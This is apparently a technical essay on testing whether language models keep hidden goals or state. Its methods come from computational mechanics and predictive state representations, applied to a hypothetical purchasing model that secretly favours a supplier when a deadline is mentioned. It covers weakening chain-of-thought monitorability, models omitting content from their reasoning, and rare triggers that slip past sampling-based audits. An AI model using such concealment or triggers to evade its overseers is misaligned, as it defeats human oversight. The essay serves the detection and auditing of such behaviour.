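Hidden reasoning is probably the most common thing a model keeps that the transcript does not show. Many models write out a chain of thought before answering, but outside users often cannot read it. According to a survey of provider documentation in *Beyond Training* (2026), OpenAI gave users summaries of the reasoning and a count of the tokens used, but not the text itself. Anthropic offered several display options, and some of its models left the reasoning out by default. When the reasoning is hidden, an outside tester can make claims only about the visible transcript, because a goal that looks stored in the cache may instead be written in reasoning the tester cannot read.

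Recurrent layers raise a different problem because they compress the past into a fixed-size memory that can outlast the text it came from. Haq (2026), in *Recursive State-Augmented Language Models*, added a memory of 64 numbers to GPT-2 small. The model received a series of clues that ruled out some of 16 possible codes, then had to name the right code after the clues were removed from its context. It scored only 4.0 to 4.4 percentage points below a model that could read all the clues. With 32 possible codes, the gap grew to 20.9 points.

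Someone reading only the final question in Haq's experiment could not tell what the model knew. In the version without randomness, they could recompute the model's memory from a log of the old clues. Haq also built a version with random updates, in which the same clues can leave the model in different states. A hidden goal in such a system could differ between two conversations with identical text.

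An ordinary transformer can also carry information from missing text if its software deletes the first half of a conversation but keeps the cache for the second half, because the remaining entries still depend on the deleted text. Qasim and colleagues tested five methods that discard cache entries to save memory, and the models then produced the same token as the full model only 5% to 28% of the time. A tester should therefore examine the model with the same cache settings its users will have.

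A tester who has the weights can check for hidden state directly:

1. Record the probabilities the model gives for each next token during a live conversation.
2. Feed the full transcript to a fresh copy of the model and compare its probabilities with the recorded ones.
3. Repeat the second step several times under normal server conditions, to see how much the numbers vary through rounding alone.
4. Continue both the live conversation and the fresh copy with the same new messages, and compare again.

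If the probabilities differ by more than rounding can explain, something outside the transcript is affecting the model. Comparing probabilities is more sensitive than comparing text because two different states can produce the same words for a while. The fourth step checks for a state whose effects appear only later, as with Liu and colleagues' Trojan horses, although no finite number of new messages can rule out such a state.

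### Reasoning that the model does not write down

Even when the full transcript determines the state, a reader may learn little from it if the model does most of its reasoning inside the network. Recent models can do more of this than earlier ones. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, which found that several properties that let monitors catch bad behaviour are weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the researchers had expected.

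One of AISI's tests used mathematics problems that the model had to answer without written working. According to a news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while earlier models in the test had reached only about 6 minutes. These times are estimates of the problems' difficulty, not of how long the models took.

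AISI also told models to leave certain content out of their written reasoning. Recent models did this better than older ones, though they still struggled to do it over tens of thousands of words. The test shows what models can do when instructed, but AISI gave no figures for how often they leave content out without being told to.

Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that models reason better without writing out their steps when their base model has lower perplexity, meaning it predicts text more accurately. Some changes in architecture have the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can make a model better at controlling what its written reasoning contains. The researchers call both abilities imperfect proxies for how hard a model is to monitor, but they expect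 monitoring to become harder as models improve. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects further evidence for the link with perplexity and asks all leading developers to publish their own figures.

One such change in architecture is the looped transformer, which passes each token through the same layers several times. GPT-6 Astra is reportedly one. Looping lets the model do more computation before it writes anything, but the text still determines the result as long as the loops involve no randomness. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) tested looped models called Ouro on eight tasks. For most tasks, the written reasoning stayed about the same length when the models ran more loops, so a tester can tell little from its length about how much unwritten computation took place.

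When a model can do more reasoning without writing it down, two of the routes to a hidden goal become easier. The model could re-derive a more complicated goal from scattered clues, or compute it once and store it. The mathematics results show that models have more capacity for unwritten reasoning, but they are not evidence that any model uses it to pursue a hidden goal.

### Can a model keep a secret number?

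Some researchers have argued that language models are stateless, meaning that nothing inside them persists from one message to the next. The most direct evidence comes from a guessing game. In *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models* (2026), Huang, Sun and colleagues told 17 models to think of a whole number from 1 to 10 without saying it. They then inserted a fixed reply stating that the model had thought of one. In separate conversations, they asked whether the number was 1, whether it was 2, and so on, 200 times for each number.

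A player who has picked a number and answers honestly will say yes only to that number. The chance of a yes to 7 is then the chance that the player picked 7, and likewise for every other number. These chances must add up to one over all ten questions, even if the player strongly prefers some numbers. The researchers used this sum as the model's score.

| Score | Models |
|---|---|
| 0 | GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o (May 2024), GPT-4o (November 2024), GPT-4.1, Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-72B, DeepSeek-V3 |
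| 0.005 to 0.045 | QwQ-32B (0.005), o4-mini (0.030), Llama-3.3-70B (0.045) |
| 0.205 to 0.640 | o3-mini (0.205), Llama-3.1-70B (0.465), DeepSeek-R1 (0.640) |
| 0.980 to 1.195 | Llama-3.1-8B (0.980), GPT-4o (August 2024) (1.085), Llama-3.1-405B (1.195) |

The paper lists the remaining model, o1-mini, at −0.005. A sum of probabilities can't be negative, so this is probably a misprint.

Seven models said no to every number, which no honest player with a number in mind would do. A score near one is less informative, because a model can reach it by chance. For example, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o scored 1.085 with ten numbers, but 2.18 with three and 0.08 with twenty.

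Huang and colleagues conclude that models judge which answer would sound plausible rather than hold a hidden choice. When there are ten numbers to choose from, "no" is usually right, so a model that judges plausibility will tend to say no each time. The results fit that explanation, but they do not show that a model cannot have a hidden goal.

The text before the question was the same in every conversation, so in a text-only transformer the cache was the same too. Such a model cannot have secretly chosen 3 in one conversation and 7 in another. It could have chosen 7 every time, which would give a score of one. With sampling randomness reduced, the August 2024 GPT-4o came close to this, answering yes to 7 in 89.5% of trials and almost never to any number other than 6 or 7. Its answers alone don't show whether it had chosen 7 beforehand or found 7 the most plausible number when asked.

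A model can pursue a hidden goal without making a secret random choice. The purchasing model that favours a supplier after any mention of a deadline can do so every time, using only its weights and the text. The game does suggest a limit on how well a model can conceal a random choice. If a model misbehaves in a random 1% of otherwise identical conversations, the decision has to depend on sampled tokens. It could make the decision when it writes the bad output, or base it on a harmless detail of its earlier wording, such as which greeting it used. Either way, the full transcript contains the tokens that determined the choice, although a reader may not recognise them.

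In a second game, the model had to think of an object and answer up to 250 questions comparing it with others, such as whether it was heavier than an elephant. A trial ended when no object on the researchers' lists fit all the answers. GPT-4o-mini contradicted itself in all 200 trials, after 41 questions on average. GPT-4o lasted 75 questions on average and completed 13.5% of trials without a contradiction.

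Huang and colleagues attribute these failures mainly to the lack of a stable hidden object, but their control experiment makes that doubtful. When they told GPT-4o the hidden object at every step and gave it the correct rankings, it still contradicted itself in 72.5% of trials. Most of the failures therefore seem to come from mistaken comparisons, which would occur even if the model remembered its object perfectly.

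Their third test was a number trick in which the model had to imagine four numbers, shuffle and discard them as instructed, and report two numbers that should match at the end. Most models almost always failed when they answered directly, and the best, Llama-3.1-405B, succeeded in 26% of trials. Models that wrote out their reasoning did better, and DeepSeek-R1 succeeded every time. Writing lets a model choose the numbers and track them in the text, so this success depends on what the model has written.

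The newest models in the study date from April 2025, before the gains in unwritten reasoning that AISI measured. Newer models might do better at the number trick or settle on a fixed number more reliably. But if they are text-only transformers and start from identical text, they still cannot make different secret choices before the question.

Whether language models are stateless depends on what "state" means. The full transcript and weights of a text-only transformer determine all the information it keeps. But it can still compute something at one token and use the result later, as Gemma-3-27B did when it held a rhyme at the line break. A model needs only that ability to store a goal.

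## Testing with causal states: do two histories lead to the same future behaviour?

The first tester of the purchasing model compared conversations to find out which openings changed the model's later replies. In effect, she was sorting histories into causal states, a concept from computational mechanics, which studies how processes store and use information about their past. *The Origins of Computational Mechanics* (Crutchfield, 2017) gives the field's central rule: "Do not distinguish histories that lead to the same predictions of the future." A tester can apply this rule without reading any activations, by running the model on chosen text and comparing its outputs.

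### The definition

Two histories h and h′ are causally equivalent if

P(future | h) = P(future | h′) for every possible future.

A causal state is a class of equivalent histories. The machine that reports whether it has read an even or odd number of ones has two causal states, however many digits it has read.

"Every possible future" includes long ones. For example, a machine might repeat each input two steps later. After the inputs (0, 1) or (0, 0), its next output is 0, but the output after that is 1 for the first history and 0 for the second. The two histories therefore belong to different causal states, but a test that stops after one output would not distinguish them.

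*Generative Sequence Modeling for Infinite Memory Processes via Predictive States* (Wieck-Sosa and Shalizi, 2026) proves a theorem that makes long futures easier to handle. A summary of the past predicts the entire future as well as the whole past does if it meets two conditions: it predicts the next symbol as well as the whole past does, and its next value depends only on its current value and the new symbol. For the machine that repeats its inputs, "the input before last" predicts the next output but fails the second condition, because updating it also requires the last input. The last two inputs together meet both conditions.

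### What the theorems establish

Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999) proved in *Computational Mechanics* that causal states are sufficient, which means that they predict the future as well as the complete history does. No summary of the history can predict better, since summarizing can only discard information. A causal state discards nothing that would improve the prediction, because all the histories in it give the same probabilities for future behaviour.

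They also proved that any other sufficient set of states refines the causal states, meaning that each of its states lies inside a single causal state, apart from histories with zero probability. To see why, suppose a state combined histories from two causal states. Its prediction would be a weighted average of two different distributions, which is always more uncertain than the two distributions are on average. In the second version of the running example, where the first token gives the goal, the reply is "a" with probability 0.9 under goal A and 0.1 under goal B, so the uncertainty is 0.47 bits under either goal. A state that combined the two would predict "a" with probability 0.5, and the uncertainty would be one bit.

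Causal states are therefore minimal. Shalizi and Crutchfield measure the size of a set of states by its entropy, roughly the average number of bits needed to record the current state. After the first token in the second version, the causal state takes one bit. A summary that also kept the next ten hints would take about 9.8 bits and predict no better. Causal states are also unique, meaning that any equally predictive set of states with the same entropy groups the histories in the same way, again ignoring histories with zero probability.

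For a transformer, the KV cache and the newest token together are a sufficient state, so they refine the causal states. If two histories lead to different behaviour in a test, their caches must differ in some way that accounts for it. But the cache may hold only the clues in the history, not a goal that the model has inferred from them.

The theorems assume a process that has been running forever and whose statistics do not change over time, whereas conversations have a beginning. But the definition and the argument about averages also work for finite histories. In the first version of the running example, an infinite run of hints would reveal the goal with certainty and leave only two causal states. A finite conversation passes through intermediate states in which the goal is still uncertain. Shalizi and Crutchfield call these states transient, and a tester will encounter them constantly.

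### What "causal" means here

Shalizi and Crutchfield use "causal" in what they call an extremely weak sense, taken from the philosopher David Hume, in which one kind of event causes another if the second always follows the first. They replace "always" with fixed probabilities. Causation in this sense does not imply that intervening on the cause would change the effect. A falling barometer helps predict rain, so two weather records with different readings may belong to different causal states, but pushing the needle down does not make it rain. For this reason, Wieck-Sosa and Shalizi write "predictive states" instead. Other researchers use that name for a list of the probabilities of chosen tests.

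The distinction affects how a tester collects histories. Suppose she takes old conversations from the purchasing model's logs and finds that the model favours the supplier more often when the customer has mentioned a deadline. Customers with deadlines may also place larger orders, and the order size may be the cause. If she instead writes two conversations that are identical except for the deadline, she has intervened on the text, and any difference in the replies is an effect of the deadline. She still doesn't know which activations carry that effect.

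### Systems that receive inputs

The original definition compares probabilities for the whole future, which in a chat includes the user's messages. It therefore picks up differences in users' behaviour as well as the model's. For example, a chat that opens in French and one that opens in English have different futures partly because French speakers tend to keep writing in French.

Barnett and Crutchfield (2014), in *Computational Mechanics of Input-Output Processes*, adapt the definition to systems that turn inputs into outputs. Two histories, each containing past inputs and outputs, are equivalent if

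P(future outputs | future inputs, h) = P(future outputs | future inputs, h′) for every possible sequence of future inputs.

Barnett and Crutchfield call these causal states, together with the probabilities of moving between them, an ε-transducer (epsilon-transducer). For a chatbot, the inputs are the user's messages and any tool results, and the outputs are the model's tokens. They prove that the new causal states are again sufficient, minimal and unique, and that every other sufficient set refines them.

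One of their examples shows how easily a tester can choose the wrong inputs. A device receives a 0 or a 1 at each step and outputs 1 only if both the current and previous inputs are 0. It has two causal states, one for each possible previous input. If the tester sends a 0, the output reveals which state the device was in. If she sends a 1, the output is 0 either way, and the device now stores that 1 instead of the earlier input, so no later input can reveal the difference. In a conversation with the purchasing model, a message withdrawing the deadline could have the same effect.

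A tester also has to decide which inputs to allow. Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues (2026), in *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems*, compare a definition that covers every possible input with one that covers only the inputs a system receives from a particular partner. In their example, an environment contains a hidden bit and gives noisy readings of it. At each step, an agent can keep the bit or replace it with a random one. If the agent can keep the bit for any number of steps, it can keep gathering evidence about it, and the environment has infinitely many causal states. If the agent keeps the bit for at most two steps in a row, the environment has only five. Baltieri and colleagues add a sixth state for actions that this agent never takes, for which the model makes no ordinary prediction.

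They define the same two options for an agent that receives observations, which is the case that matters for testing language models. If a tester admits only typical customer messages, the set of causal states is smaller and more manageable, but the result doesn't cover unusual customers or attackers. The sixth state is a good precedent for recording untried inputs as unknown rather than as showing no difference.

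### What this implies for goals

If two histories belong to the same causal state, the differences between their activations don't change the probability of any output on the admitted inputs. In the running example, the order of the hints x and y affects the activations but not the replies. A variable whose changes never affect these probabilities cannot be a hidden goal, because it fails the condition that changing a goal changes behaviour.

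Two histories in the same causal state can differ in a variable that the model uses. For example, a model might keep one count of x's and another of y's and compare them. The histories "x" and "x, x, y" belong to the same causal state although their counts of x differ, because the extra y cancels the extra x. Yet changing the count of x alone would alter the reply. The definition of a causal state covers only differences between real histories, and an experimenter who edits one variable and leaves the others as they were may create a combination of activations that no history produces.

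### Turning the definition into a test

Listing all the causal states of a language model is not practical. Even for much simpler processes, Crutchfield warns, one family of methods often finds more and more states as it receives more data. A tester can instead compare a few well-chosen pairs of histories:

1. Write pairs of histories that should differ only in the suspected goal.
2. Fix the set of inputs that will follow both histories.
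3. Obtain the model's output probabilities, or a sample of its outputs, for each history and each input.
4. Compare them, using a tolerance chosen before looking at the results.

For the purchasing model, one history might begin "We need forty chairs by Friday" and the other "We need forty chairs for reception". The tester also needs control pairs, such as "for reception" and "for the library", which differ in wording but should not in the goal. These show how much wording alone usually shifts the model's probabilities.

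If the conversation has several turns, the tester has to decide whether to let the model write its own earlier replies or supply the same replies in both histories. If the model writes them, it may name the supplier after one opening and not after the other, and any later difference could come from that text. Supplying the same replies rules out this explanation. Running the test both ways shows how much of the effect depends on what the model has written.

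Some of the inputs must involve a purchase, so that the goal can affect the model's behaviour. The inputs should also vary the obstacles to the goal, because a difference between two histories could come from the model merely remembering a detail, such as the customer's name. The tester can add messages in which the supplier costs more or has run out of chairs, and see whether the model still steers the customer towards it.

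#### Comparing the outputs

A tester who can read the model's probabilities can directly compare the next-token probabilities after each history. For longer replies, there are too many possible texts to list, so she has to sample. Comparing one reply from each history shows little, because two replies to the same prompt often differ too.

Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, give a procedure that needs only sampled text. The tester draws the same number of replies to each of two prompts and uses a separate model to score how similar in meaning any two replies are. She then compares the scores for pairs of replies to the first prompt with the scores for pairs that take one reply from each prompt. If the prompts have the same effect, the two sets of scores should look alike. To test whether a gap between them could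 be due to chance, she pools all the replies, splits them at random many times, and recalculates the gap each time. If 9 of 999 random splits give a gap at least as large as the real one, the p-value is (1 + 9) / (1 + 999) = 0.01. Every split reuses the same replies, so the test needs no further calls to the model.

Rauba and colleagues point out that two distributions may differ even when a test finds no difference, because the chosen similarity score may not detect it. This seriously limits tests for hidden goals, since two recommendations that differ only in the supplier's name may score as very similar, although the name is what the tester is looking for. She should therefore also measure the outcome named in her claim, such as the share of replies that recommend the supplier. If she tests many pairs and inputs, she also has to correct for multiple comparisons, because 100 tests at the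 5% level produce about five false alarms on average when nothing differs.

#### Choosing a tolerance

The formal definition requires exactly equal probabilities, but in practice researchers merge histories whose predictions are close enough. *Characterizing Agent-Based Model Dynamics via ε-Machines and Kolmogorov-Style Complexity* (2025), for example, puts two histories in the same state if the absolute differences between their probabilities for each next symbol add up to less than a threshold. *Dimension Reduction for Quantum Adaptive Agents* (2026) notes that merging histories with similar futures also lets an agent keep fewer states in memory, if it is allowed to make some errors.

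A smaller tolerance makes the test more sensitive, but if the tester has to sample replies, she needs more of them. Suppose she wants an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the 5% significance level. She needs about 35 replies from each history to tell a 66% chance of a particular reply from a 34% chance, and about 39,000 from each to detect a difference of one percentage point near 50%.

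Matching histories within a tolerance also means that they may not sort into distinct states. If h is close enough to h′ to match, and h′ is close enough to h″, h and h″ may still be too far apart to match, which cannot happen when matching requires exact equality. Reporting the measured difference for each pair is therefore safer than saying how many states the model has.

### The running example

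The table applies the test to a model that has learned the running example perfectly. In the second version, A and B are the first tokens, which state the goal.

| Version | Two histories | Chance that the next reply is "a" | Difference | Same causal state? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | x / y | 0.66 / 0.34 | 0.32 | No |
| First | x, y / y, x | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0 | Yes |
| First | x / x, x, y | 0.66 / 0.66 | 0 | Yes |
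| Second | A, x / A, y | 0.90 / 0.90 | 0 | Yes |
| Second | A, x / B, x | 0.90 / 0.10 | 0.80 | No |

The second version has only two causal states after the first token, one for each goal, while the first version has infinitely many. Each x multiplies the odds of goal A by 7/3 and each y divides them by 7/3, so all that matters about the hints is the number of x's minus the number of y's.

The model's own replies matter too, because in the source they also depend on the goal. Suppose the model sees a single x and then answers a query. The chance that its next reply is "a" rises from 0.66 to 0.86 if sampling produces "a" for the first answer, and falls to 0.26 if sampling produces "b". Two conversations with the same hint can therefore reach different causal states by chance. To measure the effect of the hints, a tester has to give both histories the same earlier replies.

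Longer futures make the difference between x and y somewhat clearer. The total variation distance (the largest difference in the probability of any set of outcomes) is 0.32 for one reply, as shown in the table, and 0.38 for three. It approaches 0.40 as the number of replies grows, but can't exceed that because the two hints change the probability of goal A only from 0.7 to 0.3.

The first version also shows that, with a tolerance of 0.01, two histories can each be close enough to merge with a third but not with each other. The chance of "a" is 0.8886 when x's outnumber y's by five, 0.8979 when they lead by seven, and 0.8991 when they lead by eight. Judged by the next reply, a lead of five can merge with a lead of seven, and seven with eight, but five and eight differ by more than 0.01.

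### How a rare trigger escapes

Suppose the purchasing model favours the supplier only if the customer mentions a deadline at the start and later asks for fire-rated cable. One customer message in 10,000 asks for that cable. The tester compares a history that mentions a deadline with one that does not, and continues both with random messages from customer logs.

The chance that *n* random messages include no request for the cable is 0.9999^*n*. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one, this has to fall to 0.05, so

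*n* = ln 0.05 / ln 0.9999 ≈ 29,956.

She therefore needs about 30,000 messages to have a good chance of seeing the trigger once, and she might dismiss a single odd recommendation as noise. If she averages over all messages, the trigger can change the probability of any outcome by at most 0.0001, so with a tolerance of 0.01 she will merge the two histories.

If she asks for the cable herself, the difference is easy to detect. For example, if the model then recommends the supplier 95% of the time after a deadline and 20% otherwise, ten replies from each history would usually be enough to show it.

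These two histories belong to different causal states under the definition for systems with inputs, which requires equivalent histories to produce the same outputs for every admitted input, however rare. Averaging over inputs hid the difference. The tester should therefore apply the tolerance to each input separately and report the largest difference she finds, corrected for the number of inputs.

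That helps only if the trigger is among the inputs she tries. Several recent methods search for rare behaviour more efficiently than random sampling. *PosteriorBench* (2026) addresses how to design a sampler that produces probable transcripts in which a chosen behaviour occurs. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) estimates how often a behaviour will occur from the prompts most likely to elicit it. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimates the probability of severe responses under a stated distribution of prompts. Its estimates agreed closely with direct sampling where the researchers ran both, but they did not validate the estimates for much rarer behaviour.

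All three methods require the tester to describe the behaviour to look for, and the results depend on which prompts the tester treats as possible. For the purchasing model, the tester could search for messages that make the model likely to recommend the supplier after a deadline, then send the same messages without the deadline. If the search finds nothing, the model could still have a trigger that the search was unlikely to reach, such as an arbitrary password.

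A negative result therefore holds only for the inputs tried, the length of the replies and the tolerance. For example, a tester could report that mentioning a deadline changed the chance of recommending the supplier by less than five percentage points on 500 messages, with replies of up to 300 tokens. That result would not show that the model stores no goal from the opening message.

### Two kinds of goal the test cannot separate

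Comparing histories does not reveal a built-in goal, even with every possible input and unlimited samples, because the goal is present in every context and so does not make one history differ from another. In the running example, a model that replies "a" with probability 0.9 after every history has a single causal state, just like a model that always replies at random. The test can detect a rule in the weights that applies only after a deadline, because some histories mention a deadline and others do not.

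To find a goal that is always active, the tester has to compare the model with another model on the same histories. Rauba and colleagues' procedure also works for this. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) develops a test of whether a model offered through an online service behaves like a reference copy. It considers a dishonest provider who substitutes a different model for only some prompts, which makes the change harder to detect. A built-in goal that affects only purchasing questions would be similarly hard to detect if most test prompts were about something else.

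Choosing the second model is difficult. If it has the same goal, the comparison won't reveal that goal. A version from before the suspect training is a natural choice, but that training may also have changed the model's style, knowledge and skills. The tester again needs to say in advance which outcome the goal would favour, so that she can tell the goal's effects apart from these other changes.

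The test also cannot distinguish a stored goal from a re-derived one when both produce the same behaviour. In the first version of the running example, a model that stores an estimate of the goal and one that rereads the hints give the same replies after every history. Causal states are defined only by inputs and outputs, so the two models have identical causal states. Telling the models apart therefore requires editing the cache.

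## Testing with predictive states: describing the state by the outcomes of chosen tests

Comparing two histories shows whether the model treats them differently, but a tester who suspects a particular goal usually also wants to know what the model would do after each one. A predictive state provides this by listing the probability of a certain outcome for each test in a chosen set. *Predictive Representations of State* (Littman and Sutton, 2001) proposed such lists as an alternative to models with hidden states, and argued that a state defined by observable outcomes may be easier to learn and may depend less on having the right model in advance.

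### The system-dynamics matrix

Singh, James and Rudary (2012), in *Predictive State Representations*, derive predictive states from a table they call the system-dynamics matrix. Each row is a history, and each column is a test. A test consists of a sequence of inputs and a sequence of outputs. The entry for history h and test t is the probability that the system would produce those outputs if it received those inputs after that history:

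p(t | h) = P(outputs of t | h, inputs of t)

The matrix has infinitely many rows and columns, but the first row, for the empty history, determines all the others. The probability of test t after history h is the probability of h followed by t, divided by the probability of h.

The running example has two possible inputs, a request for a hint and a query. The table shows a small part of the matrix for the first version, in which the goal has to be inferred. The belief in goal A is not part of the matrix, but it explains the other numbers.

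| History | Belief in A | Reply is "a" | Next hint is x | Next hint is x, then reply is "a" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| x | 0.7 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.45 |
| x, x | 0.845 | 0.776 | 0.638 | 0.537 |
| y | 0.3 | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.21 |

The first row gives a probability of 0.5 for x and 0.33 for x followed by "a". Dividing 0.33 by 0.5 gives 0.66, the probability of "a" in the second row.

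The theorems on causal states assume statistics that don't change over time, but Singh and colleagues write that the matrix requires "no assumption of stationarity of any sort". It starts from an empty history and allows the probabilities to change as the history grows, so it suits a finite conversation.

### Core tests and linear dimension

Every time the lead of x's over y's grows by one, the matrix gets a row that differs from all the earlier ones. But each row is a weighted average of the same two fixed rows, one for a source known to have goal A and one for a source known to have goal B. The weights are the beliefs in A and B. So the row for "x, x" is 1.724 times the row for "x" minus 0.724 times the row for the empty history in every column, including those the table leaves out.

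The linear dimension of a system is the rank of its matrix, which is the smallest number of columns from which weighted sums can produce all the others. Here it is 2. A set of tests whose columns are enough for this is a set of core tests, and their probabilities make up the predictive state. The same system can have many sets of core tests. In the running example, "the reply is a" and "the reply is b" will do. The probability that the next hint is x is then

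p(x) = 0.75 × p(a) + 0.25 × p(b).

After one x, this gives 0.75 × 0.66 + 0.25 × 0.34 = 0.58, as in the table. The weights 0.75 and 0.25 are the same for every history.

The predictive state can also be updated without going back to the history. When a new hint x arrives, the new probability of "a" is the old probability of "x, then a" divided by the old probability of x. Both are weighted sums of the core probabilities:

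new p(a) = (0.705 × p(a) − 0.045 × p(b)) / (0.75 × p(a) + 0.25 × p(b))

Starting from 0.5 and 0.5, the rule gives 0.33 / 0.5 = 0.66. Applied again, it gives 0.45 / 0.58 = 0.776.

One of the weights is negative, so the weights cannot be probabilities of moving between hidden states. Singh and colleagues identify this as the main reason predictive states can describe more systems than hidden Markov models. They cite a system with a linear dimension of 3 that no hidden Markov model with finitely many states can reproduce.

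### What each notion counts

Causal states group histories by their futures, so the number of causal states is the number of distinct rows in the matrix, while the linear dimension is the number of linearly independent rows. The first version of the running example has infinitely many causal states and a linear dimension of 2. The second version, once its first token has stated the goal, has two causal states and the same linear dimension. The number of causal states depends on how many different levels of belief in A the evidence can produce, whereas the linear dimension is 2 in both versions because there are only two possibilities.

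A process with *k* hidden states has a linear dimension of at most *k*. Those states could represent anything that affects the output, such as the topic or language of the conversation, so the linear dimension doesn't measure the number of goals.

A large linear dimension also doesn't mean the system needs a large memory. Singh and colleagues describe a row of *k* bits in which only the leftmost is visible. An operator can rotate the row in either direction or flip the visible bit. The linear dimension is 2^*k*, but the probabilities of only *k* + 1 tests are enough to describe the state if the formulas that combine them don't have to be weighted sums. For ten bits, that is 11 tests instead of 1,024.

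### Choosing tests that would reveal the goal

Nobody can write out the full matrix for a language model, but a tester can fill in a small part of it, choosing columns whose outcomes would reveal the suspected goal.

1. Write tests in which the goal would change the outcome, including some that put obstacles in its way.
2. Add control tests whose outcomes the goal should not affect.
3. Choose the histories, including pairs that should differ only in the goal.
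4. Run every test after every history, and record how often each outcome occurs.
5. Check whether the resulting list of probabilities predicts the outcomes of further tests that were not used to build it.

For the purchasing model, the tester might first ask which supplier to use when two charge the same price, then ask again when the favoured supplier charges 10% more, and finally ask for the order date as a control. An outcome such as "recommends the supplier" covers many possible replies, so its probability is the sum of theirs. Suppose the state is (0.90, 0.85, 0.99) after an opening that mentions a deadline and (0.50, 0.10, 0.99) after one that does not. The tester can then report that when the opening mentions a deadline, the model recommends the favoured supplier 85% of the time even when it costs more.

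The main advantage of predictive states for claims about goals is that each coordinate is the probability of something another tester could observe by running the same test. A direction in the model's activations, or a hidden variable called "goal", needs a further argument about what it means.

The coordinates also help detect built-in goals, which a comparison between histories cannot detect. The model that replies "a" 90% of the time after every history and the one that always replies at random each have a single causal state, but the coordinate for "a" is 0.9 in the first and 0.5 in the second. The tester still needs a reference model, or some other standard, to judge whether 0.9 is suspicious.

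#### Measuring the outcomes

James and Singh's *Learning and Discovery of Predictive State Representations in Dynamical Systems with Reset* separates finding the right tests from learning how their probabilities change. It concerns systems that can be reset, and a language model is easy to reset. The tester can load the same history repeatedly and run a different test each time, so one test doesn't affect the next.

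Outcomes longer than a single token again require sampling. In *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, Levy, Goldberg and Stickland (2026) ran a reasoning model ten times on each prompt and compared the final answers instead of the full text. Ten runs give only a rough estimate, with a standard error of about 16 percentage points when the true probability is 50%. A hundred runs reduce this to 5 points, but running 15 tests on each of 20 histories would then require 30,000 replies.

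Levy and colleagues used their samples to train a second model that takes one completed run and forecasts the results of others. One version forecasts how often the original model would repeat its answer, and another how the answer would change if part of the prompt were missing. Both were more accurate than GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 given the same text, and used less than a ten-thousandth of the estimated compute. The forecasters worked well only when they started from the weights of the model they were forecasting, so the method suits testers who have those weights. A tester could use such a forecaster to find unusual histories and then measure those by sampling, but should not rely on it to forecast a behaviour that never appeared in its training runs.

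#### Checking whether the list is complete

The fifth step of the procedure is easy to get wrong. If a predictor receives both the proposed state and the history, it may predict well using only the history, and the researcher may then credit the state by mistake. *Textual Belief States for World Models* (2026) calls this error a "leaky" state, and counts a state as sufficient only if it supports accurate predictions without access to the history. The tester should therefore predict the further tests from her list of probabilities alone, then check whether adding the history improves the predictions. If it does, the list is missing relevant information.

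An incomplete list may be enough if she cares about only a few outcomes. *Learning to Make Predictions In Partially Observable Environments Without a Generative Model* (2014) studies this case. In three-card monte, a dealer moves three face-down cards around and the player has to follow one of them. The player can keep predictions about that card's position up to date without modelling the rest of the game. In general, though, current predictions about the chosen outcomes are not enough to work out later predictions about them. For example, the purchasing model may be equally likely to recommend the supplier after either of two openings, but that likelihood may then change differently when the customer mentions a budget.

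### What an omitted test leaves out

A goal does not appear in the state if it affects only outcomes that the tester did not include. Singh and colleagues give the example of a small system with two buttons and three possible states. The first button gives a special output only in state 1, and the second only in state 2. A tester who presses only the first button cannot distinguish states 2 and 3. Longer sequences of presses don't help, because the system resets after each press.

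Adding more tests of the same type can make an incomplete list look complete. Suppose the source in the running example has a second hidden goal, set by a separate coin, which affects only its answers to a different kind of query. A tester who uses only hints and the original query will find a rank of 2, even if she adds hundreds of longer combinations of them. Her list will also pass the check for completeness if the further tests used in that check involve the same inputs. She should therefore draw those further tests from other subjects and types of task, ideally with help from someone who did not write the first set.

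### Why the next token is not enough

A summary of the history can be enough to predict the next token but not the whole future, as "the input before last" was for the machine that repeats its inputs. Hu, Ahn and colleagues (2024) prove in *The Belief State Transformer* that the vector from which a model predicts the next token can have the same defect. Their example is a source that writes either ACA or BCB, each half the time. (These letters are unrelated to the goals in the running example.) The second letter is always C, so a model can produce the same vector after A as after B and still predict the C perfectly. That vector does not determine whether the string will end in A or B.

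Suppose the first letter stands for the customer's opening, the second for a polite greeting and the third for a recommendation. The last letter then represents a goal that acts late. A tester will find no difference between the two openings by comparing only the next-token probabilities that follow them, or only the vectors that produce those probabilities.

The model still has the information when it reaches the third letter, because attention can read the first letter from the KV cache. This explains an apparent conflict with *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025), which cites a result that transformers trained to predict the next token must represent the probabilities of the entire future. Hu and colleagues accept that the residual stream contains this information, though not in compact form. It can be spread over many positions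 and layers, while their theorem concerns the single vector from which the model predicts the next token.

The design of a transformer makes this gap likely. The last layer's output at each position is used only to predict the next token, since later positions read keys and values computed from the layers' inputs. In earlier layers, the same vectors have to both help predict the next token and store information for later ones. In *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis*, Monea, Godey and colleagues (2026) added an extra step after each token to test whether these two purposes compete. The original step stores information for later tokens, and the extra one makes the prediction. The modified models predicted text better at all five sizes tested, from 53 million to 1.7 billion parameters. They also did better than a version with the same extra computation but without the separation.

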